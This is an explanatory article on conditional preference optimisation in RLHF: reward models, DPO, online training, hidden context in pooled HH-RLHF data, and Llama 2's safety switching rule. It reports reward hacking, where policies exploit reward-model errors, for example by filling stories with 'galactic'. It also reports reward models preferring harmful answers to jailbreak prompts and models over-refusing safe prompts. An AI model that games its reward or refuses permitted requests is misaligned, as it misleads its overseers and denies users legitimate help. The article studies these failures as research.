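# Conditional preference optimisation in online RLHF: training with domain, style and safety labels

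## Preference data, reward models and online training

Conditional preference optimisation is a way of training language models on comparisons between answers, where each comparison carries a label, or condition, that states its purpose. The label may be a subject area, a style, a safety rule or a written criterion. The term covers a family of methods that researchers have published under many names, rather than one standard algorithm. These methods grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers people prefer.

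Suppose someone asks a model, "How do I undo my last commit in Git?" (Git is a program that records versions of files, and a commit is one recorded version.) One answer is a single command. Another takes four paragraphs to explain what a commit is, give the same command and warn what it will do to the files. A working programmer would probably prefer the first answer, and a student in the first week of a programming course the second. Neither is mistaken. They rank the answers differently because they have different purposes, even though the prompt is the same.

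### From comparisons to scores

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a record of which answer the annotator preferred. As Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the preferred answer only has to be better than the other one, and both may be wrong. Annotators often rate how strongly they prefer an answer on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers usually reduce the rating to a single bit before training.

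A reward model turns these records into scores. Developers typically build it from a language model by adding a layer that outputs one number, r(x, y), for an answer y to a prompt x. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It gives the probability that answer a beats answer b:

P(a beats b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

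If the single Git command scores 2.0 and the long explanation scores 0.9, the difference is 1.1. σ(1.1) is about 0.75, so the command should win about three in four comparisons. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95.

Training adjusts the reward model until the recorded choices become as probable as possible. The loss, in the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give in *Direct Preference Optimization*, is the average over all pairs of

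−log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)),

where a is now the preferred answer and b the rejected one. With the scores above, an annotator who chose the command contributes a loss of 0.29. One who chose the explanation contributes 1.39, and the resulting update pulls the two scores together. Only the difference enters the formula. Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing, so a score of 2.0 means little except beside another answer to that prompt.

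Suppose 1,000 annotators compare the two Git answers. 700 judge them for programmers and choose the command, while 300 judge them for beginners and choose the other answer. The loss is lowest when σ of the score difference equals 0.7, which puts the command 0.85 ahead. The fitted scores therefore express a mild preference for the command, which none of the annotators held. A reward model trained on 1,000 people who all leaned slightly towards the command would learn the same scores. The purpose here is a hidden context, something that affected the comparison but is missing from the reward model's input. Across many answers, such pooled scores can follow a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks an option by its average chance of beating the others.

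A single score has to reflect many factors besides purpose. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's culture and the interface used to collect the choice.

### Training the policy

The policy is the language model that developers want to improve. Write π(y | x) for the probability that it produces answer y to prompt x, and π₀ for the model as it stood before this stage of training. The standard objective is to maximise

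average of r(x, y) over the policy's own answers − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The second term is the KL penalty. It averages the logarithm of π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) over the policy's own answers. This average grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answer on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring replies.

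Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the classic algorithm for this objective. It samples answers from the policy, scores them and compares each score with an estimate of the policy's usual score. Answers that beat the estimate become more probable, and those that fall short become less probable. PPO also clips the update, so once an answer's probability has moved a set distance from its value at the time of sampling, the training loss no longer favours moving it further in that direction. Clipping limits the change in a single step, whereas the KL penalty limits the total change over training. A later variant, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's mean.

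Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues began from the fact that the best policy under the objective has a known form: π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + a term that depends only on x.

The last term is impractical to compute, because it involves a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss yields the DPO loss for one pair:

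−log σ( β log [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] − β log [π(b | x) / π₀(b | x)] )

Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The update is stronger when the policy's implied ranking is wrong. Lambert notes that in practice the probabilities of both answers can fall, with the rejected one falling further.

### Offline and online training

DPO as first published is an offline method that learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, which other models may have written. Online training draws fresh answers from the policy as it changes. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of RLHF. Offline RLHF collects every comparison on answers from the starting model, fits the reward model once and then trains the policy. Periodic RLHF repeats that cycle, each time adding comparisons of answers from the latest policy.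 Online RLHF alternates between these steps in small increments, and the paper's version slightly adjusts the reward model and then the policy after each batch of 64 prompts.

Sources differ on what "online" means. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loop in which every round samples two answers, obtains a new preference, refits the reward model and updates the policy. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) counts a method as online if it samples from the policy during training, including online versions of DPO and systems whose reward model never changes. The wider definition is more useful for conditional methods because many of them keep a fixed reward model.

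Preference training works better with answers from the current policy than with answers from a fixed dataset. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared the two using the same DPO-like loss. The online runs reached a higher peak on all four datasets, though the difference was small on two, and they generally did better at a given KL distance. The gain is larger than one might expect, because the preference model that ranked the online answers had learned from the same human comparisons as the offline policy, so the online runs had no extra human information.

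*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varied how often training refreshed the copy of the model that wrote the answers. One fixed reward model chose the best and worst answers in each batch for DPO. The starting model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, won 27.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses a language model as judge. Training raised its win rate to 53.2% with no refreshes, 81.6% with a refresh every ten steps and 83.1% with a refresh at every step. Refreshing every ten steps therefore gave most of the benefit of refreshing at every step.

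Asghari and colleagues report a larger gain. Their full algorithm matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000 comparisons while using fewer than 20,000. It also selects the pairs on which the reward model is least certain, so the result does not isolate the effect of online sampling. The preference labels came from a large reward model instead of human annotators.

Online training changes the policy's answers, so the reward model has to score answers unlike those in its training data, and its errors on them go uncorrected. Reward hacking occurs when the policy gets a high score by exploiting such an error instead of giving a better answer. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) used a reward model fitted to human preferences to train a model to write stories. The reward score kept rising over 200 steps, but the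 score on an outside writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8, and by then almost every story contained the word "galactic". In a second experiment, on clinical counselling, the share of replies opening with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. A human comparing two replies would have little reason to mark one down for this opening, which is harmless in a single reply.

Developers can avoid much of this where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code. Baldo and colleagues describe such checks as the standard there. Developers still use preference models for open-ended tasks, where a change of reader or purpose is most likely to reverse a ranking.

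Retraining the reward model on the policy's new answers does not reliably prevent reward hacking, although *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) names a fixed reward model as one thing that makes hacking worse. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) analysed the loop in which the policy's answers become the reward model's next training data. They showed that poor answers with high scores can shift the data in ways that reinforce the error behind those scores. Their proof assumes a reward model whose loss has a single lowest point, which large networks do not guarantee, but they also produced the collapse in experiments, including one with a small Llama model. In their smallest networks, collapse was most likely when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent what people wanted. A reward model that does not take the purpose as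 an input is similarly limited, because no setting of its parameters can rank the two Git answers both ways.

### Adding a condition

The repair is to give the purpose a symbol of its own. Let c stand for the condition and replace r(x, y) with r(x, y, c):

P(a beats b | x, c) = σ(r(x, a, c) − r(x, b, c))

The command can lead by 1.1 when c is "expert" and trail by 1.1 when c is "beginner", so the 700 and the 300 annotators no longer contradict one another. As with the plain formula, comparisons made within a condition fix only the differences within that condition. A score of 2.0 for experts is therefore not comparable with a score of 2.0 for beginners unless something else in the training puts them on a common scale. Anyone who adds scores across conditions relies on such a scale.

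Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, apply the same idea to the data. Each pair has a separate preference label for each objective, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and these labels may conflict. Some earlier methods discarded conflicting pairs, but Vu and colleagues found that doing so indiscriminately could lose useful information and worsen the trained model.

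A condition can enter the training procedure in five places, and a system may use several of them at once.

| Place | What the condition does | The Git example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Determines which pairs developers build or keep | Keep only the pairs that annotators judged for beginners |
| Choice of reward model | Selects one of several separate reward models | Send the answer to the "beginner" reward model |
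| Reward model's input | Changes how one shared reward model scores an answer | Put "Judge this for a beginner" before the prompt and answer |
| Policy's input | Tells the policy which kind of answer to produce | Put "The reader is a beginner" before the user's question |
| Sampling | Sets how often each label, or each set of weights, comes up in training | Draw the beginner label in three cases out of ten |

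Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis (Wang, Lu et al., 2026) builds preference data from a written standard. It generates prompts and answers based on the standard, and two judges score each answer. One judge checks compliance with the standard, while the other rates overall quality without being told the standard. The method keeps prompts where compliance also improves the blind rating, then favours answer pairs whose difference in quality is consistent with the standard. Using pairs built from public statutes and no human preference labels, it raised two Qwen3 models' scores on legal benchmarks by 4.9 to 6.6 points.

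*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the conditional reward model of InternLM2, which receives a different system prompt for each domain. It also describes reward models that output several scores at once, with an extra layer that weights each score according to the task. This second design takes the condition from the prompt, so nobody has to write a label. The policy's conditioning input does not have to be text. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) conditions an image generator on whether a sample is preferred or rejected, which lets a user weight several preferences against each other during generation.

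If the reward model receives c but the policy does not, the policy must use one set of answer probabilities for every purpose behind a given prompt. Training it on r(x, y, c) then amounts to training it on the average of r(x, y, c) over the labels that come up with that prompt, weighted by how often each is sampled. If "expert" and "beginner" come up equally often, the command's leads of +1.1 and −1.1 cancel, and the policy keeps whatever ratio between the two Git answers it started with. If "expert" is more common by seven to three, the command leads by 0.44. The policy can still respond to the purpose without a label when the prompt reveals it, for example by beginning "I'm new to Git".

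If instead the policy receives the label c and the reward model does not, an answer gets the same score under every label, so training does not teach the policy to answer an expert and a beginner differently. DPO computes the reward from the policy's own probabilities, so placing the label before the prompt in each preference pair conditions both the policy and the reward.

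## What a reward model learns from pooled helpfulness and harmlessness data

In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, some preference pairs record which of two answers was more helpful, and others record which was less harmful. A developer who trains one reward model on all of them, without labelling which kind each pair is, recreates the Git example on a large scale. Researchers have worked out in some detail what such a model learns.

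### The HH-RLHF dataset

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected the data for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* from crowdworkers, who chatted with language models and saw two possible answers at each turn. For the helpfulness data, the workers asked for help with a task and chose the more helpful and honest answer. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming, and chose the more harmful answer, which became the rejected one in the pair. Bai and colleagues mostly left the workers to interpret "helpful" and "harmful". Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time.

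The base part of the dataset has 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Later rounds of collection added 74,000 helpfulness comparisons and only 2,000 for harmlessness. Helpfulness therefore makes up about 73% of the whole, the same share that Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) report in their audit of the dataset, *Beyond the Safety Bundle*.

To measure the conflict between the two aims, Bai and colleagues trained reward models on data mixtures that ran from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. A reward model trained on one aim alone scored far below the 50% expected from guessing when tested on the other, so it had learned a rule that often contradicted the annotators' preferences. Rewarding refusals of ordinary questions would be one such rule.

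Reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data did much better, especially large ones. When Bai and colleagues gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times their normal weight in the loss, helpfulness accuracy fell by 7.4% in a reward model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in one with 52 billion. They suggested that mixed reward models may first classify the data and then score the answer accordingly. If so, a large reward model can infer the missing label from the prompt, which limits what an explicit label could add.

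The conflict also affected the policies. Early in the project, many gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues blamed their method of collecting harmlessness data. Workers had picked the worse answer at each turn, so the data showed what to avoid but contained few skilful replies to bad requests. Policies could score high on harmlessness with a flat "I can't answer that", which was easier to learn than being helpful. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning partly fixed the problem.

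### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) develops a general theory of such mixtures and tests it on HH-RLHF. In HH-RLHF the hidden context, which the reward model never sees, is the instruction the annotator was following. In other data it could be the annotator's identity or the day of the week. One of the paper's examples is a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US aid for low-income students. Training on user feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less often, which benefits most users slightly but deprives poorer students of information they need to afford college.

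Let u(y, c) be the utility of answer y in context c, meaning how good the answer is by that context's standard. In the theory, an annotator in context c always picks the answer with the higher utility and splits ties evenly. P(a beats b) is then the share of contexts in which a is better than b. In this notation, the Borda count of answer a is:

B(a) = average over b of P(a beats b),

where an answer's comparison with itself counts as one half. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry training on pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda counts. The fitted score of a exceeds that of b exactly when B(a) exceeds B(b).

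Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the lowest point of the loss, a small change to any single score makes no difference. For the score of answer a, this condition works out as

average over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = B(a).

The left side is the overall win rate the reward model predicts for a, and the right side is a's true overall win rate. The fitted scores therefore predict every answer's overall win rate correctly, even when they mispredict particular match-ups. If we replace r(a) on the left with a variable t, the average rises as t rises, so an answer with a higher win rate must have a higher score.

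The theorem assumes that annotators make unlimited comparisons between uniformly sampled pairs of answers. As *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out, it also assumes that the reward model can give each answer any score. A neural network uses the same parameters to score every answer, so its ranking only approximates the Borda order. HH-RLHF also has far fewer comparisons than the theorem assumes, typically one worker's choice for each pair. The reward model therefore has to combine evidence from similar prompts and answers, and the theorem indicates what it will learn but doesn't guarantee it.

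If some answers come up more often than others, the same proof works with an average weighted by how often each answer appears. The ranking then depends on how developers sampled the answers. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user and three answers. Raising the third answer's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reversed the order of the other two, although nobody's preferences had changed and the data was unlimited. In online RLHF, the policy writes the answers, so their mix changes as the policy does, and a reward model refitted on pooled comparisons can change its ranking for that reason alone. A label removes this effect if people who share it also share one set of Bradley–Terry scores, because the Borda order then matches the order of those scores however developers sample the answers.

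### A worked example

Suppose a user asks, "How do I get into a car without the key?" The candidate answers are full instructions, a partial answer that explains which services can open the car and what proof of ownership they will ask for, and a refusal. Sixty percent of the comparisons come from annotators judging helpfulness, who rank the full answer first, the partial answer second and the refusal last. The other 40% come from annotators judging harmlessness, who reverse that order.

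The full answer beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons. The Borda counts are:

- Full answer: (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.567
- Partial answer: (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.500
- Refusal: (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.433

The full answer, which is the majority's first choice, scores highest. The Bradley–Terry scores that best fit this data are about 0.27 for the full answer, 0 for the partial answer and −0.27 for the refusal. These scores imply that the full answer beats the partial answer 57% of the time and the refusal 63% of the time. The true figure is 60% in both cases, so the predictions are correct on average but each is off by about three percentage points.

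Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that an answer's Borda count equals its average percentile position across the contexts. The full answer ranks first in 60% of cases and last in 40%. Its Borda count doesn't depend on how much better it is when it ranks first, or how much harm it does when it ranks last. Expected utility, the average of u(y, c) over the contexts, does depend on those amounts. The table gives three sets of utilities consistent with the rankings above. Each cell lists the utilities of the full answer, the partial answer and the refusal, in that order.

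| Utility when judged for helpfulness | Utility when judged for harmlessness | Expected utility | Best answer by expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 0 | 0, 8, 10 | 6, 8, 4 | Partial answer |
| 10, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 10 | 6, 1, 4 | Full answer |
| 10, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 20 | 6, 1, 8 | Refusal |

All three rows produce the same comparisons, and therefore the same pooled reward model. In the top row, the partial answer nearly satisfies both groups, but the model ranks it second. In the bottom row, the possible harm is serious enough to make refusal the best choice, but the model ranks refusal last.

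The option that most people like best can lose under the Borda count. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red above green and green above blue, while three rank blue above red and red above green. Adding up the pairwise wins gives red 7, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins although three of the five people like blue best. If those three falsely ranked red last, blue would win with 6, ahead of green with 5 and red with 4. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have the same incentive to misreport their preferences.

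How developers process the choices can change the voting rule. Some take a majority vote on each pair and keep only the winner. According to Halpern and colleagues, training on such labels follows the Copeland rule, which ranks options by the number of head-to-head contests they win. Blue would then come first in the colour example. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a similar result by Xiao and colleagues, in which RLHF respects pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison.

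A pooled reward model follows a voting rule, and the winner can differ from the answer with the highest average utility. It is therefore imprecise to say that the model represents the "average user". Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, instead describe a "mythical user" whose utilities best explain the pooled comparisons but who may not resemble any real person. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) extends the point to every preference-learning objective, since each implies some collective decision rule.

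Pooling can favour compromise answers in some cases and divisive ones in others. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count tends to rank broadly acceptable answers above divisive ones. This happens in an example from Shirali and colleagues, where one group of users strongly prefers long summaries, a second strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. The medium summary narrowly wins on the Borda count, although its average utility is the lowest of the three. The top row of the table above shows the opposite error, in which a divisive answer beats a good compromise.

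Gölz and colleagues calculated how much such errors can reduce average utility. Their measure, distortion, is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the trained policy. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and the parameter s measures how reliably users choose the answer they value more. If each user supplies one comparison, every training method has a distortion of at least about s/2 in some cases. For RLHF, the worst-case distortion is at least about s, and it can grow exponentially with s when the policy must stay within a set KL distance of its starting model. A typical population may lose much less than in these worst cases.

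### What comparisons can and cannot reveal

Under some conditions, pooling recovers the order of expected utilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues split the utility of each answer into its average over contexts and a deviation from that average. They prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks the answers by expected utility if the deviations of different answers are independent, follow the same distribution and can differ by small amounts. Ordinary carelessness fits these conditions, as when an annotator misjudges every answer by a random amount.

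In HH-RLHF, switching the aim from helpfulness to harmlessness raises the value of refusing a dangerous request and lowers the value of answering it in full, so the two changes are linked. The same switch hardly affects the value of two soup recipes, so the size of the change also depends on the kind of answer.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the order of expected utilities from unlabelled comparisons, even with unlimited data. Suppose answer a is always worth 0, while answer b is worth 3 in half of the contexts and −1 in the other half, for an average of 1. If b is instead worth 1 and −3, its average is −1. Annotators split evenly between a and b in both cases, so the data is identical even though the correct rankings are opposite. Any method therefore gets at least one of the rankings wrong.

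This proof assumes that annotators never choose the answer they value less. When choices are partly random, larger differences in utility produce more lopsided results, so the comparisons carry some information about strength of preference. Shirali and colleagues found that this is still not enough to learn average utility from anonymous data, but that a little information about the annotators helps. Their correction to DPO needs only a second comparison by the same person for each one in the dataset.

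Labels solve only part of this problem. In the car example, they would show that one ranking is for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. But all three rows of the table would still fit the data, because labels do not put helpfulness and harmlessness on a common scale. A developer would still have to decide how much weight to give each one, or which label applies to a given request.

### How often the pooled reward model prefers a harmful answer

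Siththaranjan and colleagues first checked the theorem on artificial data, where the options were numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility was the number itself. From 0.8 upwards, a hidden coin toss made the utility either twice the number or zero. Every option's expected utility therefore equals its number, and the option at 1.0 is the best. But its Borda count is only 0.55, while that of an option just below 0.8 is about 0.9. The scores that the pooled model learned closely followed the Borda count.

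They then trained three reward models on HH-RLHF, each starting from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. One learned from helpfulness labels, one from harmlessness labels and one from both. They tested the models on 187 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each prompt was paired with one safe answer and one harmful answer, taken from ChatGPT and Claude. They measured how often each model scored the harmful answer higher, and how often it agreed with human annotators on the dataset's helpfulness test.

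The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of pairs, and its helpfulness accuracy was 72.6%. The harmlessness model scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7% of pairs, but its helpfulness accuracy was 49.5%, no better than guessing. The combined model was in between on both, at 25.1% and 68.2%. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the theorem to explain the 25.1%: a harmful answer to a jailbreak is usually more helpful than a refusal, and in the pooled ranking this helpfulness can outweigh the harm.

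Because the experiment did not train a policy, it shows which answers the reward model would encourage, but not how often a policy trained on it would give them. Online training would also find and reinforce high-scoring answers outside the 187 pairs, so the final rate could be higher or lower than 25.1%.

### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning for cases where nobody recorded the context. The method gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number. The range should be narrow when the contexts agree on an answer and wide when they disagree.

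They built two versions. The mean-and-variance version outputs an average score μ and a spread σ for each answer, and treats the scores as normally distributed. Its predicted probability that a beats b is

Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The categorical version divides the scale from 0 to 1 into ten evenly spaced scores and gives each one a probability. Both versions learn from ordinary preference pairs, with no labels.

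The spread of scores can reveal hidden context in a dataset, as measured by r-squared. This is the variance of the average scores across answers, divided by the sum of that variance and the typical variance within an answer's range of scores. A value near 1 means that the prompt and answer explain almost all of the variation, and a low value suggests that the input is missing relevant information. The mean-and-variance version had an r-squared of 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the combined data. The categorical version had 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mixture, but their values can't be compared with each other, since 0.53 is the categorical version's result for harmlessness data alone and the mean-and-variance version's result for the combined data. The values for single-purpose data are also below 1, as expected when annotators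 disagree.

The range also lets the developer score answers more cautiously, by using an answer's 0.01 quantile instead of its average score. Only 1% of the answer's distribution lies below this value. For a normal distribution with average μ and spread σ, it is μ − 2.33σ. Suppose a harmful answer has an average of 1.0 and a spread of 1.0, while a refusal has an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.3. The harmful answer has the higher average, but its 0.01 quantile is −1.33, below the refusal's −0.20. Siththaranjan and colleagues found this pattern with a request for a Wikipedia-style article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign.

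| Reward model trained on the combined data | Harmful answer preferred | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came entirely from the cautious score. With average scores, both versions ranked the harmful answer first more often than the standard reward model did. Using the cautious score reduced the categorical version's rate to 13.4% (25 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model), but it also lowered helpfulness accuracy by two points. With the cautious score, the mean-and-variance version ranked the harmful answer first in only nine fewer pairs than the standard model did.

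The method does not identify the purpose behind a disagreement, so the cautious score penalises any disputed answer, whether the dispute is about safety or something harmless such as length. The formula also treats the scores of the two answers as independent, although a change of purpose often raises one and lowers the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when the learned ranges match the true ones. They acknowledge that a developer who knows the purpose of each comparison could instead train separate helpfulness and harmlessness models and combine them explicitly. But the harmlessness model's rate of 3.7% is not a fair target for such a combination, because that model was useless for judging helpfulness.

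### Prompts that reveal their purpose

The main objection to this case for labels is that the domain is often clear from the prompt. If the prompt determines the label c, then r(x, y, c) depends only on the prompt and the answer, and a sufficiently flexible reward model can learn it without c. A label helps only to the extent that the prompt leaves the purpose uncertain.

In the original HH-RLHF data, a prompt leaves little uncertainty about whether it came from the helpfulness or the harmlessness part. Chehbouni and colleagues ran an automatic topic analysis on both parts and found that the only topic they shared was general talk between person and assistant. The helpfulness part covered subjects such as cooking, history and holidays, while the harmlessness part covered subjects such as digital piracy and alcohol. Bai and colleagues showed that a language model's internal activations also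 separate the two kinds of prompt. They used these activations to build a detector, trained only on helpfulness prompts, that measured how unusual a new prompt was. Given one prompt of each kind, it rated the harmlessness prompt as more unusual about 85% of the time, and about 94% of the time once it had been given ten harmful examples.

When Siththaranjan and colleagues first trained reward models on the combined data with its original labels, the models scored responses for helpfulness or harmlessness depending on the type of prompt. To stop the prompt from revealing the aim, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the dataset for the opposite aim. This also made the combined data half helpfulness and half harmlessness, whatever the original proportions. The rate of 25.1% and the r-squared of 0.53 come from this relabelled dataset, in which prompts carry no clue to the aim,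 so they probably overstate the harm of pooling the original data.

Bai and colleagues' experiment with summaries supports the objection too. They added comparisons of article summaries to the helpfulness and harmlessness data, and large reward models trained on the mixture did as well on each task as models trained on that task alone. Every prompt in the summary data began by asking for a summary, so the prompt itself served as a task label.

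But a reward model can misjudge a prompt's purpose when it relies on superficial clues. Chehbouni and colleagues found that words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. They trained three small language models on the dataset with DPO and tested them on safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones. GPT-2 Large refused 0.1% of these after training on the helpfulness data and 33.7% after training on the full dataset. On a related test about discrimination, it refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans, but only 20% of those with the word "older". The identity terms explain some, but not all, of the over-refusal. When Chehbouni and colleagues removed every training prompt that contained one of 50 such terms, refusals of safe prompts fell from 33.7% to 23.2% for GPT-2 Large and from 26.0% to 21.4% for OPT, but rose slightly for Pythia,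 from 16.0% to 17.2%.

Labelling a question that mentions Muslims as one that calls for a helpful answer would not be enough, because the reward model also needs helpfulness comparisons on such questions, and HH-RLHF has relatively few. The "harmless" label would also be misleading. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the answers that the dataset marks as the more harmless of a pair. Only 11.8% were acceptable refusals or explanations. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to answer properly, and 43.7% were harmful but less so than the alternative. A reward model conditioned on this label would learn to prefer garbled replies to offensive ones, but it would see few examples of good replies.

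## Safety labels in Llama 2 and in Controllable Safety Alignment

For the Llama 2 chat models, Meta trained separate reward models on helpfulness and safety comparisons instead of pooling the data. It then used a fixed rule to choose which of the two scores the policy would learn from (*Llama 2*, 2023).

### Meta's two reward models

Meta's annotators wrote a prompt and chose between two answers from different versions of the model. For the safety data, they wrote prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour and picked the safer answer according to written guidelines. They also recorded whether each answer was safe in itself. In 18% of these pairs only the preferred answer was safe, in 47% both were, and in 35% neither was.

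Meta argues for separate helpfulness and safety reward models because a single model would have the harder task of both recognising adversarial prompts and judging which answer was better. Both reward models started from a chat model. The helpfulness model's training data included some safety comparisons, and about 10% of the safety model's data concerned helpfulness. Meta found that this 10% especially helped the safety model rank pairs in which both answers were safe.

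The table shows how often each reward model agreed with human annotators. The "clearest pairs" are those where the annotator rated one answer "significantly better".

| Test data | Safety reward model | Helpfulness reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta safety, all pairs | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| Meta safety, clearest pairs | 94.3% | 89.9% |
| Meta helpfulness, all pairs | 56.2% | 63.2% |
| Meta helpfulness, clearest pairs | 64.6% | 80.7% |

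Each reward model did best on its own subject. The safety model was poor at judging helpfulness, but the helpfulness model came within two points of the safety model on safety. This fits Bai and colleagues' finding that large reward models handle mixed data fairly well. However, on the clearest safety pairs, where mistakes matter most, the helpfulness model was wrong 10.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for the safety model. Meta did not compare the two models with a single one trained on all the data, so the figures don't show how much training separate models helped.

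### The switching rule

Write R_s for the safety score and R_h for the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. During PPO, Meta combined them as follows:

R_c(x, y) = R_s(x, y) if prompt x has a safety tag or R_s(x, y) < 0.15

R_c(x, y) = R_h(x, y) otherwise

The tag marks prompts that might elicit an unsafe answer. Meta then applied the logit function, log(R_c / (1 − R_c)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 1. Next it "whitened" the results, shifting and rescaling them to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Finally it subtracted the KL penalty, with β set to 0.01 for the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and 0.005 for the two larger ones.

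In one of Meta's examples, a user taking part in a comedy roast asks for some "hilariously spicy" jokes. *Llama 2* gives answers from models trained with different amounts of safety data, along with both scores. The last two columns below show the rule applied to those scores, including the logit before whitening.

| Answer | R_s | R_h | Logit with a safety tag | Logit without a tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
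| Jokes about stupidity and a mother's weight | 0.05 | 0.65 | −2.94 | −2.94 |
| Jokes about age and wrinkles, with a reminder not to hurt anyone | 0.18 | 0.66 | −1.52 | 0.66 |
| An objection, then two mild jokes | 0.91 | 0.48 | 2.31 | −0.08 |
| A refusal with advice to be witty | 0.94 | 0.41 | 2.75 | −0.36 |

Without a tag, the first answer's safety score is below 0.15, so that score becomes its reward. The other three are scored on helpfulness, and the jokes about wrinkles score highest. With a tag, all four are scored on safety, and the refusal scores highest. If the logits in a batch averaged 1 with a standard deviation of 2, whitening would turn the refusal's 2.75 into 0.88. If the refusal's log-probability had risen by 20 since the start of training, the KL penalty at β = 0.005 would then subtract 0.1.

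The tag matters because the threshold misses many unsafe answers. On Meta's safety test data, 89% of the answers scoring below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe answers. The other 45% would receive a helpfulness score if their prompts were untagged.

The rule also does not strictly prioritise safety. On an untagged prompt, an answer with a safety score of 0.14 gets a logit of −1.82. A needless refusal with a safety score of 0.70 and a helpfulness score of 0.04 gets −3.18, so training would favour the answer that the rule classes as unsafe. *Llama 2* includes a refusal with those scores, in reply to a playful invitation to go out for pizza. This happens because the two scores were trained separately and share no common scale.

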